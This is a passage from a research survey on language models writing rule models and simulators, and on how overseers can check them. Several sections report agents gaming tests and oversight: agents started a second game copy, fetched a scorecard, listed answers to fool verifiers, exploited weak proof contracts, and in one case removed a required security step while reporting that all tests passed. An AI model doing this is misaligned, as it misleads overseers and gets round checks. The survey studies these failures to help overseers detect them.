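Across all six models, 136 attempts ended with a plan that failed and 28 with no plan. A failed plan usually comes from rules that are too permissive or from a wrong effect. It can also come from a mistake in the problem file, or from the step that translates the plan into the simulator's action names, which went wrong for about 2% of correct plans. If the planner finds no plan, the rules are probably too strict or an effect is missing, although some searches may have run out of time.

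The balance was the other way round in 2024. For LLaMA-2 70B, the planner found no plan in 44% of cases, and in another 14% the generated domain refused a plan that the true rules allow. Only 12% of the domains allowed a plan that the true rules forbid. Better models probably explain part of the change, and the two set-ups differ in many ways. But feedback from a planner also seems to matter, as DeepSeek v4 Flash's results with fewer tools suggest:

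| Tools available | Invalid PDDL | No plan found | Plan fails | Plan works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File editing only | 12 | 7 | 19 | 68 |
| Plus syntax checker and planner | 3 | 2 | 28 | 73 |
| Plus a model that reads the plan | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |

With the syntax checker and planner, 14 more problems got a plan, but the number of plans that worked rose by only five, while the number that failed rose by nine. Laule and colleagues ran each version once, so the exact split may be partly luck. The direction makes sense, though, because when the planner finds no plan, the language model can respond by loosening the rules, but when the rules are already too loose, the planner still returns a plan and there is no sign of an error.

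The plan reader made the largest difference in Ring and Peg, where a robot sorts coloured rings onto pegs. It raised the number of working plans from 12 to 28 out of 30. Without the reader, the language model often missed the rule that a robot can't take a ring from underneath another one. The description never mentions this rule, presumably because it seemed obvious.

The reader sees the description and the plan but not the PDDL, so it can object to an impossible step but can't notice when the domain wrongly excludes a good plan. The check also depends on whether the language model can spot the problem. Gemma 4 wrote valid PDDL for 92% of the problems, but it often failed to point out faults in its plans, and 29% of its attempts ended with a plan that didn't work.

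Permissive errors were also common where no planner was involved. Hu and colleagues examined the 101 domains that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for their benchmark with two worked examples. They judged 24 correct, 12 didn't parse, and 65 had errors of meaning. These 65 domains contained 91 errors between them:

- 27 preconditions that were missing or incorrect, and 10 that were superfluous;
- 26 effects that were missing or incorrect, and 6 that were superfluous;
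- 13 wrong or missing facts and actions;
- 9 differences from the reference that didn't change the meaning.

The published categories group missing preconditions with incorrect ones, and an incorrect precondition can allow too much, forbid too much, or both. Still, omitting a condition seems to have been more common than inventing one, which is bad for an overseer.

Better feedback may help. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) uses known plans and *landmarks* to guide repairs. A landmark is a fact that every successful plan must make true at some point. In the locked room, holding-key is a landmark for getting inside. The two-step plan never makes it true, so checking the plan against this landmark would reveal the missing precondition. Known plans can reveal the opposite error, because some of them will fail under a draft that is too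 strict.

Landmarks seem especially promising for oversight because people can often state one without writing a full domain. For example, a manager may know that every large refund needs approval first, even if they couldn't list the preconditions of each action in the refund system.

### Agents that test what they write

*AGENT2WORLD* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) splits the work between several agents. The first searches the web for background that the description leaves out, and the second writes the rule model. Two others test the model, one by writing unit tests and the other by trying to carry out tasks inside it. The second agent uses their reports to revise the code, for two or three rounds. The paper evaluates the system with three tests, including the Text2World benchmark, which has the same first author.

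These are the Text2World results for GPT-4.1-mini:

| Set-up | Parses | F1 for preconditions | F1 for effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax corrections only | 78.2% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| One agent with web search and code tools | 79.2% | 60.1% | 66.0% |
| The full team | 93.1% | 63.7% | 68.2% |

The full team raised the precondition score by 14 points over syntax corrections alone, but a single agent with tools achieved most of that gain. Moving from the single agent to the team raised the share of domains that parse by 14 points and the precondition score by less than four, so the extra agents seem to have helped mainly with producing a valid file.

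The repair rounds also left most scores on Text2World unchanged. The final version scored better than the first in 14% of cases and worse in 7%. Hu and colleagues found that repair tended to remove errors of form first, such as functions with the wrong number of arguments, and that most of the remaining errors were about what actions do.

Training produced a similar pattern. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,526 records of agents writing and repairing rule models. They kept a record only if the final version passed the agents' own tests. After training, the share of Llama's PDDL domains that software could parse rose from 28% to 45%, but its score on preconditions, which state when an action is allowed, rose only from 16.4% to 17.4%.

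The gains were larger for simulators in Python. On a benchmark of 18 control environments, Agent2World and an earlier tree-search method called GIF-MCTS both predicted about 91% of next states correctly in the environments with discrete actions. But a planner scored 0.83 with Agent2World's simulators and 0.68 with GIF-MCTS's, on a scale where random actions score 0 and a planner with the true environment scores 1. Without the agent that writes unit tests, Agent2World's accuracy in these environments fell by 30 percentage points and the planner's score by 0.45. In the environments with continuous actions, even the full team of agents predicted only 36% of next states correctly.

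In the third benchmark, agents wrote 32 small text games that need common sense, and GPT-4o graded them. About 90% of the games ran, but only 15% were winnable. An unwinnable game has a missing action, a missing effect or an overly strict condition somewhere on every route to the goal. Surprisingly, many of these faults survived even though one of the agents had tried to play each game. Some may be grading mistakes, but with a gap this large, the fact that a simulator runs is a poor reason to trust it.

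### Simulators with no reference engine

All these studies measured errors against a true domain or environment, or at least had an outside grader. A company that wants a simulator of its own refund process may have only the written rules. Schwoebel and colleagues designed their OpenWorld framework for this case. The user describes the state, the actions and the rules, and declares some *invariants*, which are facts that must hold in every reachable state. A language model then writes the transition function, which has to meet these conditions:

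| Condition | What it can catch | What it can't catch |
|---|---|---|
| The code parses and has the required form | Syntax errors and wrong arguments | Any wrong rule |
| It runs on a set of probe cases | Crashes on those cases | Wrong answers that don't cause a crash |
| It keeps the invariants on those cases | Errors that lead to a forbidden state | Restrictive errors, and permissive errors that lead to a normal-looking state |
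| A second language model finds no fault (optional) | In principle, any conflict with the written rules | Misreadings that both models share |

The first three conditions would accept this program for any environment:

```
def transition(state, action):
    return dict(state)
```

A program that returns the state unchanged whatever the agent does has the right form, never crashes, and keeps every invariant that held beforehand. It is also as restrictive as a rule model can be. Someone would notice at once that nothing works, so this program isn't a serious danger, but it shows why invariants can't detect restrictive errors. When a program wrongly refuses an action, the state stays as it was, and that state already satisfied the invariants.

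Well-chosen invariants can catch permissive errors. To expose the missing condition about the key, the user could declare that the key can't be on its hook when the door is unlocked. If a probe case tries the unlock action at the start, the draft produces that state and OpenWorld rejects it.

Now suppose the agent may hang the key back up after using it. The door can then legitimately be unlocked while the key is on its hook, so the invariant no longer holds. Because an invariant describes one state at a time, it can't distinguish an agent that used the key and put it back from one that never touched it. The user could fix this by recording in the state how the door was opened. For the same reason, an organisation has reason to keep approvals and identities in the state, so that an invariant can refer to them.

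OpenWorld's programs are also awkward as legality checks because, by design, an illegal action does nothing and there is no separate list of legal actions. In one accepted program shown in the paper, which models a software team, the action "fix" removes up to two bugs. If there are no bugs, "fix" changes nothing, so from the outside it looks the same as an illegal action. An overseer would need a separate function for legality, like the ones in the game experiments.

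Four small language models wrote 48 programs, and OpenWorld accepted all of them, so the acceptance rates were almost uninformative. Schwoebel and colleagues also compared the programs with correct versions they had written by hand. The accepted programs gave the right answer on 100% of test cases for one language model, 98% for another, and 87% and 85% for the other two.

Repair improved the acceptance rate more than it improved the accuracy of the accepted programs. When a 3-billion-parameter model had only one attempt, 62% of its programs passed, and those were right on 62% of test cases. With up to four attempts, all of its programs passed, but they were right on only 65% of test cases. These figures are rough because there were only eight runs of each kind. Even so, an overseer who judged by the acceptance rate would overestimate how much the rules had improved.

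A 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs that were right on every test case when the environment had four interacting rules, but accuracy fell to 53% with eight rules, 25% with 12 and 15% with 16. Models this small can run on a laptop, and much larger ones can handle more rules, as the generated chess programs show. In planning research, *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) also uses size, measured as the total number of preconditions and effects, as one indicator of how hard a domain is to write. Anyone using a generated simulator should test it on an environment with about as many rules as the real one, since success with four rules may not predict success with 16.

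The choice of test cases also matters. Schwoebel and colleagues trained a simple program to memorise 10,000 recorded steps and predict each new step from the most similar old one. It reproduced eight full runs of 20 steps without a mistake, but was right on only 30% of the cases designed to exercise every branch of the rules.

Without a correct version to compare against, the user can ask for several programs and see where they disagree. Schwoebel and colleagues tried this with 30 programs on 900 combinations of program and test case. The majority answer was always correct, so disagreement with it identified every error and raised no false alarms. The researchers caution that a misreading shared by all the programs would go unnoticed. A disagreement gives a reviewer a specific state and action to look up in the written rules, which is easier than reading the whole program.

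## Tests where the agent must discover the rules by acting

In the tests so far, the language model received a rulebook, a description or a set of recordings. An agent in an unfamiliar environment may have to write the rules from a record of its own actions.

WorldCoder, the 2024 agent that writes its model of the world in Python, started this line of work. But *OPINE-World* points out that someone has to give WorldCoder a symbolic description of the scene, such as a list of objects and their positions. Newer agents have to work out that description from the screen.

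### Games without instructions

Most of the recent evidence comes from one benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). An agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do or how to win. The score for each completed level is the number of actions first-time human players needed, divided by the number the agent needed, then squared, so an agent that takes twice as many actions scores 25%. Later levels count for more. There are 25 public games and 110 harder private ones. At release, the best language model scored 0.5% on the private games used for testing.

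### Replaying the agent's own history

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) presents an agent that has to keep its understanding of each game in a Python program. OpenAI's coding agent Codex writes a transition function, a planner and a *renderer*, which draws the screen expected in each state.

*Replay verification* tests this program against the agent's history. A script starts from the opening state, applies every action the agent has taken, and compares each predicted screen with the recorded one. All 4,096 cells must match. The agent may patch a screen it can't explain, but the script prints a warning for each patch, which gives a reviewer a list of screens the rules don't yet cover.

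*OPINE-World* uses a looser version of the test. A machine-written program first extracts facts about the objects on the screen, and the test compares only those facts. If the program misses a small switch, the test can't detect a mismatch involving it. Comparing whole screens avoids this problem, but the agent must then explain decorative details too.

Between levels, a controller prompts Codex to simplify the program by replacing special cases with shared rules. Many programs fit a short record, and Rodionov expects the simpler ones to carry over better to the next level. Simplifying also discourages programs that just list the recorded cases.

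The agent then plans inside the program. A *plan executor* carries out the plan in the real game and, like the monitor in *OPINE-World*, stops at the first wrong prediction. Codex can still bypass the executor and play directly, so an overseer could not rely on it as a legality check.

With GPT-5.5, the agent fully solved 15 of the 25 public games and averaged 58%. With GPT-5.4, it solved eight and averaged 41%. Results on individual games varied a lot. In one game, GPT-5.4 scored 100% and GPT-5.5 scored 58%. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes settles on a wrong rule model early and keeps refining it instead of looking for alternatives.

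In earlier runs, which Rodionov discarded, one agent appears to have started a second copy of the game and used it to try moves without penalty. Another appears to have downloaded a public scorecard or similar material. Agents with fewer constraints on how they worked were more likely to do such things. If an agent can reach the real engine, a good score is no evidence that it wrote good rules.

### Four versions of one agent

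The May agent combined an executable model, simplification and replay verification, so its score couldn't show which of them helped. In July, Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions, each adding one requirement to the last:

- The text version has to describe the rules of the game in prose.
- The executable version also has to maintain a program of the rules and a planner, in any form it likes.
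- The simplification version also receives the prompts to simplify.
- The verification version also has to reproduce the recorded screens exactly, and receives templates and testing scripts for doing so.

All four can write and run Python. The text version may use a quick script to work out a move, but it doesn't have to keep one. The experiment therefore measures the effect of requiring a lasting rule model, which is what an overseer would want to know.

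Each version played the 25 public games once with each of two language models at two levels of reasoning effort. The middle columns show how much each added requirement changed the average score, in percentage points. The last column compares the verification version's price-weighted token use with the text version's.

| Language model and effort | Text version | Adding an executable model | Adding simplification | Adding verification | Verification version | Token cost |
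|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | −0.6 | −2.9 | +8.6 | 39.2 | 1.8 times |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | +4.1 | +8.4 | +0.6 | 53.7 | 2.1 times |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | −7.7 | +7.2 | +7.3 | 65.6 | 3.2 times |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | −2.8 | +3.4 | +1.7 | 74.8 | 3.3 times |
| Average | 51.5 | −1.8 | +4.0 | +4.5 | 58.3 | 2.6 times |

Requiring a program without a test lowered the score in three of the four settings. Rodionov suggests that with GPT-5.5, maintaining the simulator took effort away from solving the game. Simplification helped in every setting except the weakest, where the agent may have been reorganising a model it hadn't yet got right. The verification version scored highest in all four settings, sometimes narrowly.

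The individual gaps are very noisy. With GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, the verification version beat the text version in ten games, lost in ten and tied in five. Its average lead was 2.3 points, with a standard error of about 7.5. In one game the verification version scored 4.8, though it had scored 100 on the same game with the weaker model. That drop lowered its average by 3.8 points, which is more than its lead.

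The consistent order is better evidence. If the four versions were equally good, the verification version would come first in all four settings only about once in 256 experiments. The language model mattered much more. Moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the text version's score by 25 to 32 points.

It is also unclear how much of the last step is due to replay itself. Besides the instruction to match the screens, the verification version received templates, a fixed structure and ready-made scripts, and nothing forced it to run the scripts. No version had verification without simplification.

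Verification didn't reliably stop the agent from getting stuck either. In a set of runs excluded from the results because a computer restart interrupted them, the version with verification spent 1,008 actions on a game's first level, which takes a person 61. Rodionov later added a prompt, sent after repeated failures, that asks what the world model might be missing. GPT-5.5 scored 82.0 with this prompt and a faster connection to the game, up from 74.8.

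Rodionov then repeated the comparison of the text and verification versions with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. At extra high effort, the verification version scored 99.0 and the text version 92.3. At maximum effort, the scores were 98.8 and 96.0, and both versions finished all 183 levels. The verification version needed 7,758 actions, compared with 10,111 for the text version and 17,135 for people, but it used 3.4 times as many tokens as the text version.

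This is fairly good news for an overseer. A developer who required a tested rule model from these agents would have paid two to three times as much for computing and probably lost no performance. Requiring code without a test looks worse, because it seems to have reduced performance somewhat and would have given the overseer a program that nobody had compared with the record.

### High scores with and without a rule model

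By late July several systems had scored close to 100% on the public games. The table combines figures from Rodionov, *OPINE-World*, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, and *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026). The systems used different language models, and their developers reported the scores themselves.

| System | Public score | Does it keep an executable rule model? |
|---|---|---|
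| Tycho | 100.0% | Optional; the agent can ask a second agent to build one |
| Retrodict | 99.9% | Its rules must reproduce past play, but need not be code |
| Rodionov's verification version | 99.0% | Yes |
| Rodionov's text version | 96.0% | No, only prose |
| PRO-LONG | 94.6% | Not required; it keeps a searchable log of play |
| OPINE-World | 84.3% | Yes |
| DreamTeam | 38.1% | Yes |
| Polyphony | 19.8% | Yes |

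A rule model is neither necessary nor sufficient for a high score. Two of the systems that keep one are at the bottom of the table, and the text version scored well without one.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two kinds of test on the private games, neither of which required a rule model. In the first, GPT-6 Astra could carry only its visible notes from one move to the next, and its best score was 62.7%. In the second, it could also keep its internal reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and it scored up to 99.9%.

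The open notes are partly readable. They record objects, coordinates and plans in a shorthand such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". But Astra did much better when it could keep information where no overseer could check it. These results weaken the case that agents need explicit rule models to perform well, so the main reason to require such models is now that overseers can check them.

Agents sometimes write rule models without being told to. When ARC Prize ran Astra with PRO-LONG, which let it execute code, Astra wrote separate programs for one maze game's walls, combat and moving patrols, plus another that compared its predictions with the screen. But an overseer can't count on this, because Lehmann and colleagues found that newer Claude models don't build a rule model unless prompted.

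Their updated study also suggests that the extra computing is becoming less of an objection. With four late-2026 models, every way of organising the agent averaged at least 98.7% on the public games. GPT-6.2 Sol reached 100% for about $31, compared with $2,986 for Claude Opus 5 less than four months earlier. At that price, tripling the computing cost would hardly matter for these games.

### Winning without learning the rules

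Lehmann and colleagues also tested whether more accurate rule models lead to better play. Using Claude Opus 4.8, they compared four arrangements: no rule model, a model that the playing agent writes, a model that it can request from a second agent, and automatic repair whenever the model fails a replay. Automatic repair produced models that matched the recorded transitions much more accurately, but it scored 83.1, while the agent that could request a model scored 88.5.

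With one run per arrangement, the difference of five points could easily be luck. But a more accurate program doesn't always make the agent more successful. The program may predict every movement on the screen and still be wrong about the goal, and an agent that knows the route to the goal doesn't need to know what all the other objects do.

Scoring by the number of actions makes the problem worse, because the better an agent plays, the less evidence it leaves about what the rules forbid. Suppose the locked room were a level in such a game, and people typically needed three actions: take-key, unlock, enter. An agent that took the same three actions would score 100%, but its record couldn't reveal that a rule model had omitted the need for a key. Testing that condition would take one extra action and lower the level score to (3/4)², or 56%.

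The record is short in practice too. Claude Opus 5 finished the public games in 6,641 actions, an average of 36 per level. The 3/n bound doesn't apply to such a record, because the agent chose the actions and used the results to repair its program.

First-time predictions are stronger evidence than reproducing past screens. When the plan executor compares a predicted screen with the real one, it tests a program that was written before the result was available. An overseer should check how often the program's predictions were right before each action, as well as whether it can now reproduce the whole history. First-time predictions still cover only the actions the agent chose to take.

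*OPINE-World* has the agent explore as well as pursue goals, to get more varied evidence. The system keeps statistics on what each action has done to each type of object, and directs the agent towards combinations it has rarely tried or that have given mixed results. Mixed results suggest a missing condition, because in a deterministic game the same action in the same state can't have two outcomes.

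Removing the statistics lowered the score by 20 points, so this kind of exploration seems worthwhile in these games. It could also uncover restrictive errors, which a search for goals tends to miss.

### Separate laws for an unpredictable world

ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic, but *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) studies Crafter, a survival game resembling Minecraft in which zombies and other creatures move partly at random. The paper's system, OneLife, has to learn the rules from a single life with no stated goal. It receives the state as structured data, whereas the ARC-AGI-3 agents receive a picture.

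A language model explores first, surviving for about 400 steps, compared with 100 for random play. The system then finds each part of the state that changed in the recording. For each change, a language model writes one or more small Python *laws*, each with a precondition and an effect. Under the mining law, a player who faces stone, holds a pickaxe and uses the general action "Do" gains one stone.

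Some laws will be wrong, and some will conflict. OneLife therefore fits a weight θ for each law, according to how well the law predicts the recording. If several laws make a prediction about the same fact, the probability of the value v is

p(v) ∝ ∏ᵢ φᵢ(v)^θᵢ

where φᵢ(v) is the probability that law i gives to v. Suppose one law gives a 90% chance that the door will be unlocked and has a weight of 1, while another gives 20% and has a weight of 0.5. The score for "unlocked" is 0.9 × 0.2^0.5, or 0.40, and the score for "locked" is 0.1 × 0.8^0.5, or 0.09. The combined prediction is an 82% chance that the door will be unlocked. A law with a weight of zero has no effect.

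Khan and colleagues tested the model by having it rank the true next state against several states that break the rules, with seven to 11 options in all. OneLife ranked the true state first 18.7% of the time, compared with 8.5% for random guessing and 13.0% without fitted weights. In the other cases, about four out of five, it ranked a rule-breaking state first. WorldCoder never ranked the true state first, probably because it writes a single deterministic program, which can't represent a zombie that might move either way.

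It did better at choosing between plans. In three scenarios, each with one good and one bad plan, simulations with the learned laws always ranked the good plan higher. In one, the player can make a sword before fighting zombies or attack at once. The true damage rates were 2.0 with the sword and 1.0 without it. The laws predicted 2.03 and 1.67, so they greatly overestimated the damage rate of attacking at once.

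The separate laws make review easier. Each is short enough to check on its own, and someone who knows only about mining can review the mining law. A reviewer can correct or delete one law without changing the code of the others, and can use the weights to decide which laws to doubt first.

One of the printed laws allows the player to make a stone pickaxe with one piece of wood and one stone, but leaves out that a crafting table must be nearby. A person who knows Crafter could find this error quickly. OneLife's method makes such permissive errors likely, because a failed attempt to make a pickaxe leaves the player's inventory unchanged and doesn't prompt the language model to write a law about crafting. Later failures can reduce the faulty law's weight, but fitting weights can't add the missing condition.

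But an overseer has to read the laws together. One printed law predicts that skeletons stay still and another predicts that they wander, so a skeleton's predicted behaviour depends on both laws and their weights. For a legality check, someone would also have to decide how likely an action must be to succeed before it counts as allowed.

In *WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the agent learns Python rules that predict only whether an action will succeed or fail, which makes them closer to a legality check. For example, making a tool fails if there is no table nearby, a kind of condition that OneLife's law lacked. Each rule returns a yes or no, a reason and a suggestion, which the agent uses to revise its plan. After four rounds of learning, the agent succeeded at 98% of simulated household tasks.

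But the resulting file is only a partial set of rules. A language model makes the first prediction, and the system keeps the smallest set of rules that corrects the most wrong predictions. A reviewer who reads the file therefore sees only these corrections and may not see conditions that the language model already predicts correctly.

The rules also describe what works rather than what is permitted, so a payment above the agent's limit would count as a success if it went through.

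## Experiments on gaming the acceptance test

Most of the wrong rules described so far look like mistakes. Pressure to pass a test can also produce wrong rules. This is a form of specification gaming, in which a program passes the test without fulfilling the test's purpose. A rule model could also be wrong because its author benefits from a looser rule.

| Failure | In the locked room | Seen in experiments? |
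|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | The manual doesn't mention the key, so the language model leaves out the key condition | Often, in games, PDDL domains and simulators |
| Rule model fitted to its test | The program lists the recorded states with the right answer for each | Clearly in logic puzzles, with only hints in rule models |
| Rule model loosened for its author | The agent needs to get in, has no key, and deletes the key condition | Not directly |

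Suppose the only recording is the successful run take-key, unlock, enter. This program fits it perfectly:

```
def legal_actions(state):
    if state == {"in-hall", "locked", "key-on-hook"}:
        return ["take-key"]
    if state == {"in-hall", "locked", "holding-key"}:
        return ["unlock"]
    if state == {"in-hall", "unlocked", "holding-key"}:
        return ["enter"]
    return []
```

These answers would pass the unit tests that Lehrach and colleagues build from recorded steps, but the program contains no rule about doors or keys. Its last line determines what happens in every state outside those steps. Here that line refuses every action, so switching on the lamp is enough to stop the agent. If it returned every action instead, the program would still pass the tests but would allow nearly anything.

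### Listing the trains

The clearest evidence of fitting comes from *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, April 2026), which tested language models on 1,000 logic puzzles at 20 levels of difficulty. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, and states which trains go east and which go west. The model has to write a short logical rule that picks out the eastbound trains.

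In the paper's example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car:

```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).
```

Some models just listed the answers:

```
eastbound(train0).
```

Both versions label the two trains correctly, so a verifier that checks only the labels accepts both. Some lists were harder to recognise. In one puzzle, GPT-5 wrote a list in the form of a rule that checked whether the train had any of several cars, each identified by name.

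Helff and colleagues detect the trick by running the model's finished answer on a copy of the puzzle in which the trains and cars have new names but the same colours and other properties. The red-car rule still works on the copy, but the list fails because the copy has no train0. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes on the original and fails on the copy. The test requires only the answer, so it works on commercial models whose reasoning is hidden.

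The table covers the 250 hardest puzzles. The last column is the score a label check would have given, counting both shortcuts and real solutions.

| Model | Solved with a real rule | Shortcuts | Score on a label check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 77% |
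| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 1% |

A label check would have put GPT-5 nano first, although it found a real rule in only 3% of these puzzles.

Across all the puzzles, GPT-5 mini's shortcuts rose from 0 to 32 to 84 as its reasoning effort went from low to medium to high, and its real solutions rose too. Of the 498 total shortcuts, 458 came in the harder half of the levels. But GPT-5 nano produced 368 of them, so these totals mostly reflect one small model.

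Helff and colleagues blame the shortcuts on *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks each answer and the result becomes the reward. None of the models without this training took shortcuts. That comparison is weaker than it seems, because the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three open Olmo models trained this way took no shortcuts either. The third, which was trained this way for longer, took 13.

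Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, changing only the verifier. One copy was rewarded based on the label check and the other based on the renamed puzzles. With the label check, the label score and the score on renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. Then the label score kept rising while the score on renamed puzzles levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

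The researchers caution that they studied one kind of puzzle, and that a larger model might behave differently in training. The renaming test also can't show whether a model represents the shortcut as a shortcut, so the lists disguised as rules don't prove that the model intended to deceive.

Renaming would be an easy test to run on many rule models. In a warehouse with 40 rooms, a tester could give every room a new number and check that the list of legal actions changes only in the numbers. The tester has to keep any name that the rules depend on. If only account 117 may approve refunds, renaming that account would make a correct rule fail the test. Renaming also can't find a missing condition, because a draft that lets the agent unlock doors without a key will still do so after the doors are renamed.

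### Hints of fitting in rule models

Schwoebel and colleagues ran a more relevant test. They gave language models 1,000 random steps from a simulated software team, without the rules, and asked for a program. The program from a 30-billion-parameter coding model reproduced about 90% of the steps the model had seen but was right on only 33% of cases designed to cover every branch of the rules. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 43% on those cases, compared with 100% when it had the written rules.

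As in the train puzzles, the output fits well but contains no rule. The models may have tried to find a rule and failed, since nothing reported suggests that they just listed the steps. The difference hardly matters to an overseer here, because testing on new cases reveals both problems.

Repeated failure on a test doesn't always lead a language model to fit its rules to the test cases, at least when nobody has trained it against that test. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), the July study with the hidden tiebreak, the language model could usually have passed once it saw the expected scores, by adding a special case for each position that the tiebreak decided, but it left those positions wrong.

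Some researchers warn the model in advance. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) tells the model in its prompt that the samples are a few draws from an endless supply of layouts, and asks for the shortest rule that fits instead of special cases. Adding a warning takes almost no effort, but researchers still need hidden tests to find out whether it worked.

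### Weak contracts in Dafny

Even a formal proof, which covers every input, may not be immune to this problem. In the programming language Dafny, each method has a contract. The *requires* clauses, or preconditions, state what must hold before the method runs, and the *ensures* clauses, or postconditions, state what must hold afterward. A verifier then tries to prove that the code meets the contract.

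In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, an MIT thesis from May, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 618 Dafny problems, each with an English description and a ready-made contract. A proved program earned a reward of 1, and one that only compiled earned 0.1. The average reward on 265 held-out problems rose from 2.2% to 58.1%.

Tan then looked at the answers to five of those problems and found very short programs. In a problem about packing cowbells, the contract required only that the result be at least zero, so the model returned zero. In a problem about the area of a farm, the contract included a helper function that computed the answer, and the model's program called the helper. Both proofs were correct. The reward already excluded programs that changed the contract or switched off verification, so the model had earned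 it without doing either.

Five problems are too few to estimate how much of the 58.1% came from weak contracts. Tan had another language model rate the 2,334 tasks in a wider benchmark and kept 1,149, leaving out those with unfaithful, revealing or trivial contracts. On these, the reward peaked at 24.7% and then fell to 9.7%. These lower rewards are consistent with a large contribution from weak contracts, but the new tasks were also harder and used a different answer format. Later training let the model retry after seeing the error messages, and raised the share of proved programs from 9.7% to 31.1%.

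Stronger models also find gaps in specifications. *Vero* (2026) let agents choose which program to write and prove correct. One problem asked for the optimal arrangement, and agents submitted a program that tries every ordering. This program is easy to prove correct but far too slow to use, and the specification had no speed requirement.

*SpecAgent* (2026) checks for contracts that leave too much open. It writes a small program that calls a method twice with the same inputs, and the verifier then tries to prove from the contract that the results are equal. This proof must fail for the cowbell contract, because 0 and 5 both meet its requirement that the result be at least zero. The farm contract would pass because it fixes the answer exactly, so the check can't detect a contract that gives the solution away.

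Nobody in Tan's experiment wrote a weak contract on purpose, which is worrying for an overseer. A rule model that omits the duty manager by mistake is weak in the same way. A planner may find the gap by searching, and an agent trained under that rule model could learn to exploit it habitually.

### Generous verifiers and strict ones

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied how different flaws in a verifier affect training. In their setting, which is close to a legality check, a policy allows or blocks an agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and earlier violations. There are only 124,416 combinations of these features, so a program can work out exactly which features each decision depends on.

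The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain decisions by citing the features responsible for them. Each run used either an exact verifier or a deliberately flawed one. Before this training, the model's true score was 0.731. The table shows one run with each type of verifier, and the reported scores come from the last training steps.

| Verifier | Flaw | Score it reported | True score on new policies |
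|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.932 | 0.838 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores needlessly cited features | 1.000 | 0.667 |
| Recall only | Also ignores needlessly cited features | 1.000 | 0.692 |
| Noisy | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.515 | 0.678 |
| Out of date | Lacks one rule of the policy | 0.619 | 0.875 |

The sufficiency verifier rewards explanations that cite enough features to determine the decision. Citing nearly every feature always passes this test, and the trained model did that. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when only three mattered.

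The paper recommends a verifier that scores too low over one that scores too high, because generous verifiers did more damage for the same amount of error. In absolute terms, the noisy verifier did about as much harm as the sufficiency one. But the noisy verifier's reported score was poor, so a developer would have noticed a problem, whereas the generous verifiers reported perfect scores while the model got worse.

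The direction of the effect seems reliable. In ten further runs with different software and models, training on the sufficiency verifier always gave a lower final result than training on the exact verifier, although the gap was much smaller and within the noise in three of them. However, the experiment concerns explanations, and it included no model larger than 4 billion parameters.

The out-of-date verifier did no clear harm in training because it still ranked good explanations above bad ones. It would be much worse as a legality check, since it gave the wrong decision for 2% to 10% of all combinations, depending on which rule was missing.

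In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) automatically generated awkward inputs to find flaws in verifiers. One group of tests used *tool calls*, the structured messages with which an agent operates other software. A checker that looked only for the required fields accepted 87% of the wrong calls. Adding a check on the tool's name reduced this to 75%, and also checking the values in the fields reduced it to 37%. The strictest checker accepted none of them.

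But all 500 calls in each set were wrong, so a checker that rejected every call would also have scored perfectly. This more or less happened in a smaller trial, where an existing validator accepted none of 80 wrong calls because, as Ray points out, it couldn't read any of them.

A test suite for a legality check therefore needs plenty of actions that should pass. To improve agents' safety rules, *AutoSpec* (2026) compares them with labelled records of what agents did, and looks for both safe behaviour that the rules block and unsafe behaviour that they miss.

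### A separate author for the tests

When one model writes both a program and its tests, it can make the tests easy. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-collusion and separates the jobs, training one model to write code that passes and another to write tests that the code fails. The test writer may read the code, so it can target weak points. Separate authorship alone doesn't remove the problem, which comes from the incentive. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a test writer rewarded only when correct programs pass will tend to write trivial tests.

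*Code-A1* also runs every test against a known correct solution to fix wrong expected answers. An overseer with a reference engine could do the same. If the overseer has only a written policy, someone has to judge, when a test fails, whether the rule or the test is wrong.

Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, automate part of that judgement. They altered the tests in coding tasks to contradict the written description. Agents given these tasks often make the tests pass anyway. In one case, an agent removed a security step that the task explicitly required, then reported that all tests passed.

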